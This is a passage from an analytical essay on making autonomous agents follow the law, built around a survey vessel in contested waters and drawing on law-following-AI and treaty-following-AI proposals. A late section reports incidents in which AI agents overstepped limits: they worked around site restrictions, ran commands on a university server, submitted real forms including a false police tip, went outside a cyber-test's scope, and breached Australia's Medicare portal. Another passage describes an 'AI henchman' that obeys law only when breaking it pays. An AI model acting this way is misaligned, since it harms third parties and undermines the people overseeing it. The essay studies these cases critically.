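3. Punishment afterwards is too weak on its own. Breaches can be hard to detect, a company may lack the money to pay for the harm, and legal immunities often protect governments.
4. Agents can read the law. Current models can reason about statutes in ordinary language and search for new ones, so programmers don't have to encode every rule in advance.
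5. The law already limits other agents in this way. A human agent, such as a broker, has no duty to obey an unlawful instruction, and a state grants a company its charter only for lawful purposes.
6. Law is a more legitimate limit than a developer's own values. Elected legislatures make it, and courts can settle disputes about what it means.

They conclude that the law should require developers to build agents that follow it, at least where the stakes are high. They don't ask for perfect obedience to every law, and they care most about the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law. They think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power. They leave robots aside, but most of the six steps apply equally well to a ship's planner.

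O'Keefe and colleagues call the alternative an "AI henchman", a loyal agent that obeys the law only when breaking it would bring no net gain. They compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped by police. A route planner that treats the expected fine as the cost of a violation works the same way. It would obey B and ignore A because only B patrols. A regulator who looked only at its dealings with B would think it law-abiding.

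### Whose law deserves obedience

The sixth step is the weakest for a ship abroad. O'Keefe and colleagues write mainly about the United States, and they assume that every act in the two scenarios they use to illustrate the danger falls under US jurisdiction. Within one democracy, it makes sense to prefer statutes to the values of an AI company's staff. But in the contested water, both reasons for trusting the law over the developer are missing, because an operator from state C never voted for A's permit law or B's reporting rule, and no court has authority over both states unless they accept it.

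A defender could also argue that a state's authority over its own waters does not depend on a visitor's consent, and that C presumably wants A's ships to obey C's law in return. These are good reasons to obey a foreign law where nobody disputes the territory, but they don't help an operator choose between two claimants.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent in doubt could act on its prediction of how a court would rule. The agent would have to ignore improper influences, so it could not treat an act as lawful just because it could bribe the judge or hide the evidence. They acknowledge that many rules never reach a court. In the running example, this method gives two answers, because A's courts would probably hold that the survey needs A's permit, while B's courts would probably hold that A's law has no force there. The designer still needs a choice rule to determine which court's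 ruling the agent should predict.

### Too many laws, and bad ones

In August 2025, more than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes their objections. One is that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as speed limits. Automatic compliance could also give force to rules that officials rarely apply. Suppose A has an old statute, unenforced for decades, that bars foreign craft from anchoring within sight of a lighthouse. A human captain might never hear of it, but a vessel whose software checked all of A's statutes would not anchor there.

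O'Keefe and colleagues would consider letting an agent run some legal risk, so the designer has to decide how much. With a limit of 1% and the 100-metre position error used earlier, the vessel would have to stay about 233 metres outside A's stored line.

An agent that refuses too often also loses customers. If one manufacturer's vessel takes the 80 km detour and a rival's does not, an operator who never expects to meet A's police will prefer the rival's. The market may therefore reward agents that break the law for their operators, which is a reason to legally require that agents obey it. But if only one flag state imposed this requirement, some owners would register their ships elsewhere.

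Refusals can also discriminate. As Lawfare explains, a model might learn that men commit more violent crime and refuse a man's request that it would fulfill for a woman. An agent that screens shipments for sanctions could discriminate by nationality in the same way.

A harder objection is that some laws are unjust. Suppose B required every vessel to report boats carrying refugees so that its patrols could send the refugees back to danger. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that law should be an agent's only limit, and they think legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. A designer could make the agent refuse acts the law forbids but let a person decide whether to carry out acts the law requires. The vessel would then never survey without a permit, and its master would decide whether to report the refugees. But B's ordinary reporting rule also requires an act, so the master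 would have to approve those reports too, perhaps once for the whole voyage.

### Agents that follow a treaty

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose an answer to whose law an agent should follow, at least when a state deploys it. The agent would follow instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. Because the states that join the treaty agree on its text, none imposes its own law on the others.

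They are mainly interested in future agreements about AI itself, such as a ban on using agents to attack another country's critical infrastructure. Governments find these agreements hard to make because checking compliance can expose secrets. If a government could prove that its agents would refuse to breach the treaty, its partners would need to inspect less of what the agents do. But that proof would itself require some inspection, and a government could keep other agents hidden.

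A and B could write a short treaty for the contested water under which either state's permit allows a survey, every vessel reports to a joint office, and neither state gives up its claim. Government vessels from both states could then follow the same text. The law of the sea convention would not be enough, because it does not settle whether A or B is the coastal state whose consent researchers need.

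An agent could also exploit loopholes in the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider two ways to guide how it interprets the text. It could follow the ordinary international rules on interpreting treaties, which require good faith and attention to a treaty's purpose, or the treaty could set up special rules and an arbitration body. The second would suit A and B better, since they could get a binding answer to a disputed question. But they would have to agree on the treaty first, and the proposal doesn't cover private vessels.

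### When the law permits the entry

Some conflicts between law and task disappear when the rule base includes the law's exceptions. States have long allowed foreign ships in distress to shelter in their waters. In 1884, storms drove the American schooner *Rebecca* into the Mexican port of Tampico with goods meant for Texas. Mexican officials treated the entry as smuggling and seized the ship. In 1929, a US–Mexican claims commission ruled against Mexico because the ship had entered to escape the weather.

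An uncrewed ship has a weaker claim to shelter. In 1995, the Irish High Court considered the case of the *Toledo*, a damaged cargo ship that Ireland had turned away after its crew left. The court held that the right of refuge is mainly humanitarian, so a state may refuse a ship that threatens serious harm if nobody's life is at stake.

The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which matter for government vessels, also limit the excuse of distress to breaches where there was no other reasonable way to save lives. Necessity can cover other interests, but only if the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and did not seriously harm another state's essential interests. A state that helped bring about the danger generally cannot rely on either excuse. Saving a survey robot would hardly qualify as necessity, but preventing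 a large oil spill might.

Suppose a storm catches the survey vessel on the detour when it has enough battery to travel 30 km. A sheltered bay in A's zone is 12 km away, and the nearest harbour outside both claims is 45 km away. To invoke distress, the software needs evidence that the danger is serious and that no lawful refuge is within range, which its sensors and charts can provide. It also needs maintenance and departure records to establish whether the operator caused the problem, for example by sending the vessel out half charged. Programmers can encode the exception as a permission that overrides the ban on entry, conditional on these facts.

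| Exception | What the system must establish | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Serious danger, no lawful refuge within range, no fault by the operator | An operator sets the danger threshold low to get a shortcut |
| Rescue | People in danger whom the vessel can help | An attacker sends a false distress call to lure the vessel across the line |
| Necessity, for government vessels | A grave threat to an essential interest and no other way to avert it | A navy presents an intelligence mission as an emergency |

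If the vessel may continue to Q by the direct route after the storm, the shelter exception saves the operator 80 km. Designers can remove most of the temptation to misuse the exception by preventing it from ever helping the task. They can require the vessel to keep its survey instruments off, notify A why it has entered, and leave on the side it came from unless that would be dangerous.

Rescue needs a lower standard of proof, because people could die if the vessel ignores a real call. The vessel should forward the call to a rescue centre and start towards the people while the master checks it. This exception is just as strong for a vessel without a crew, because the people in danger are not aboard it. An uncrewed vessel can still relay messages, mark the position or carry a life raft.

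The coastal state may still reject a distress claim when the emergency is genuine. In April 2001, a US Navy surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, killing the fighter's pilot, and landed on the island without permission. The United States said the damaged aircraft had sent distress calls and was entitled to land, while China said it had entered Chinese airspace illegally. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. If the aircraft had been uncrewed, the United States could not have argued that landing was necessary to save the crew.

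### Allies under different rules

Armed forces work under rules of engagement, which are orders on when and how they may use force. Each state issues its own, based on its laws, treaties and policies. The United Kingdom and Germany, for example, have joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions, but the United States has not. A task that is lawful for one state's vehicle can therefore be forbidden to another state's vehicle in the same coalition.

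Suppose C and its ally D each send an armed drone to escort the survey vessel, and an unidentified boat approaches to seize the vessel. C's rules allow warning shots to protect property, so its drone may fire them. D's rules allow warning shots only to protect life, and nobody is aboard the vessel, so D's drone may not fire.

In Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*, US Air Force planners ask how to coordinate such differences in "mosaic" warfare, where sensors, decision-makers and weapons from several countries combine and recombine quickly. They also ask what gives an autonomous system its nationality, and they invite proposals without offering one themselves.

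In a 2025 thesis, also summarized on the Air University page, Lars Okmark argues that the law provides no clear way to establish the nationality of a crewless ship. He warns that an autonomous naval vessel of uncertain status could cause a diplomatic crisis by entering contested waters. The problem is probably smaller among allies than between rivals, since Fletcher and colleagues found that five allies already treat uncrewed craft as ships in at least some situations.

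Existing coalition practice suggests some ways to encode national rules:

| Arrangement | Warning shots in the example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Every vehicle follows the strictest rules in the coalition | Neither drone fires | One partner's restriction binds everyone |
| Each vehicle follows its own state's rules | Only C's drone may fire | D may still be helping C to do what D forbids |
| A national officer approves each use of force | The officer decides within national rules | Approval takes time and needs a working link |

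For a fast-moving mission, the second arrangement is the most practical. Each vehicle would carry its own state's rules, and the software that assigns tasks would offer each task only to vehicles allowed to perform it. The software also has to check what the other vehicles contribute. If D's drone sends C's drone the boat's position, D has helped with the shots. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state shares responsibility for another's wrongful act if it knowingly helps and the act would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. If D's restriction is only a policy, sharing the position may be lawful. The rule base should therefore record whether each restriction comes from a treaty, a national law or a policy.

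When coalition partners' national rules conflict, each government retains final authority over its own forces. A coalition commander can usually add restrictions but cannot order a partner's forces to break their national rules. In some coalition air headquarters, national officers called red card holders can veto missions for their own country's aircraft. A veto that takes an hour is too slow for drones that exchange tasks in seconds, so governments would have to approve categories of tasks in advance and keep human approval for the rest.

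Refusing by default can be dangerous in combat. Lawfare points out that a weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target could endanger the allies who rely on it, while one that is too permissive could kill civilians. Some legal judgements are also hard to reduce to fixed rules. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage, and Lawfare quotes a German view that "no abstract calculations" are possible for this comparison. Programmers can encode forbidden places and weapons, but a commander should make the comparison.

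### What software agents did when a restriction blocked the task

Recent incidents show that a capable software agent may not stop when it meets a restriction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models taking unintended actions on outside websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic says the impact was minimal. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the company describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish the task as given.

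Some of the cases were closer to mistakes than disobedience, so a rule against working around restrictions would not have prevented them all.

| Outcome | What went wrong | Would a rule to stop at restrictions have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude obtained public data without paying the required fee | It worked around a restriction | Yes |
| Claude ran commands on a university's server to finish a calculation | It continued after an error in the permitted tool | Yes |
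| A research model submitted a real government form | The practice copy was no longer available | Only if a missing practice copy counts as a reason to stop |
| Claude submitted a form it should have left unsubmitted | It expected another confirmation page | Probably not |
| Claude sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police | Its instructions did not forbid submitting forms | No, because there was no restriction to stop at |

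The last two cases resemble problems at sea. The model that predicted another confirmation page misjudged where the line was, like a vessel with a position error. In the police case, the instructions barred actions such as logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention forms. A planner that allows everything its rules don't forbid has the same weakness.

In a more serious case, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations. The testers had deliberately turned on internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses on its generally released models were off. The rate is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but the incident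 shows that giving an agent a simulated target does not reliably keep it inside the simulation.

An OpenAI agent also caused an incident across a national border. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. Australia's government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

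The breach shows how a software agent can come under another state's law without any vehicle crossing a border. Australia's computer-crime law can apply to conduct abroad if the result occurs in Australia. But a person commits its offence of unauthorized access only if they intended the access and knew it was unauthorized. A developer who gave the agent an innocent task may have had neither the intention nor the knowledge. O'Keefe and colleagues list this as an open problem for their proposal, because many laws depend on a state of mind and lawyers disagree about whether an AI system can have one.

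According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models requires them to fail a task rather than work around the rules. It also ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. The draft would have ruled out the first two outcomes in the table. When THE Journal reported on it in September, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence yet of how well models follow it. A revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

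A rule like Microsoft's still needs a definition of failure. If A withdraws the permit halfway through the survey, the vessel should keep the data it collected lawfully, report which part is missing and explain why. If the operator's software scores a half-finished survey as zero, developers who train the planner on those scores will reward it for finding a way around the permit.

### Who answers for a breach

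Suppose the vessel surveys A's zone without a permit because its supplier left A's permit law out of the rule base. Several parties could be responsible, on different legal grounds:

| Party | Possible ground | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | It carried out the survey without A's permit | It may be beyond the reach of A's officers |
| Maker | It supplied defective software | Product liability mainly covers injury and damage, not unlicensed surveys |
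| Flag state | It failed to supervise its ships properly | A private ship's breach does not by itself make the state responsible |
| Commander, for a military craft | Failure to prevent crimes by forces under command | A machine may not count as someone who can commit a crime |

The operator is the natural first choice to hold responsible, because it chose the voyage and benefits from the survey. The autonomous-ship code also keeps a human master responsible for the ship. But putting all the blame on the user can be unfair. Lawfare describes a "responsibility gap" when an AI system uses criminal means to carry out an innocent instruction, since the system behaves much worse than the person who gave the instruction.

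O'Keefe and colleagues would let the law impose duties at several stages. A developer might have to take reasonable care that an agent follows the law, while a company that deploys a lawless agent might be liable even if it was careful. A user might be liable only for knowingly using one. In the running example, this would put much of the burden on the supplier that omitted A's law. It would also give the supplier a reason to publish which states' laws its rule base covers.

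Courts would also need a standard for judging the machine. One proposal in the workshop proceedings would treat an AI system as unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the average for all humans and AI systems doing the same work. This could work for collisions, because there are records of collisions involving crewed ships. It would be harder to apply to unlicensed surveys, because nobody knows how many crewed ships conduct them undetected.

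Some participants doubted that liability would make companies more careful. Insurance covers many of their losses, and insurers have done little to improve practices in the similar field of cybersecurity. Few participants disputed that liability is a weaker deterrent for a government's AI agents than for its human officials.

O'Keefe and colleagues would also place legal duties on the agent itself. Critics at the workshop worried that this would draw attention away from developers. Others argued that an agent with duties would also need rights, such as a lawyer and an appeal. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that recognizing the agent as an actor makes clear what its developers are creating and should answer for. Maas and Olasunkanmi avoid the problem by giving the agent no duties and attributing its acts to the state that deployed it. This is simpler and leaves A with a government to hold responsible.

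For private vessels, A would have to show that the flag state failed to meet its own duties. In a 2015 advisory opinion on illegal fishing, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that a flag state is not liable if it took all necessary and appropriate measures to prevent its ships from breaking the rules. A's case would be stronger if C had certified the vessel without checking whether its rule base covered foreign permit laws.

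None of these parties can be held responsible for a breach that nobody reports. Claude sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September. The police had marked the tip as spam, but called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials said in October that AI companies must now notify affected parties about security incidents involving their models. The survey vessel's operator should likewise tell A about an unlicensed survey as soon as the log shows it, even though A has no patrols there and might never find out otherwise.
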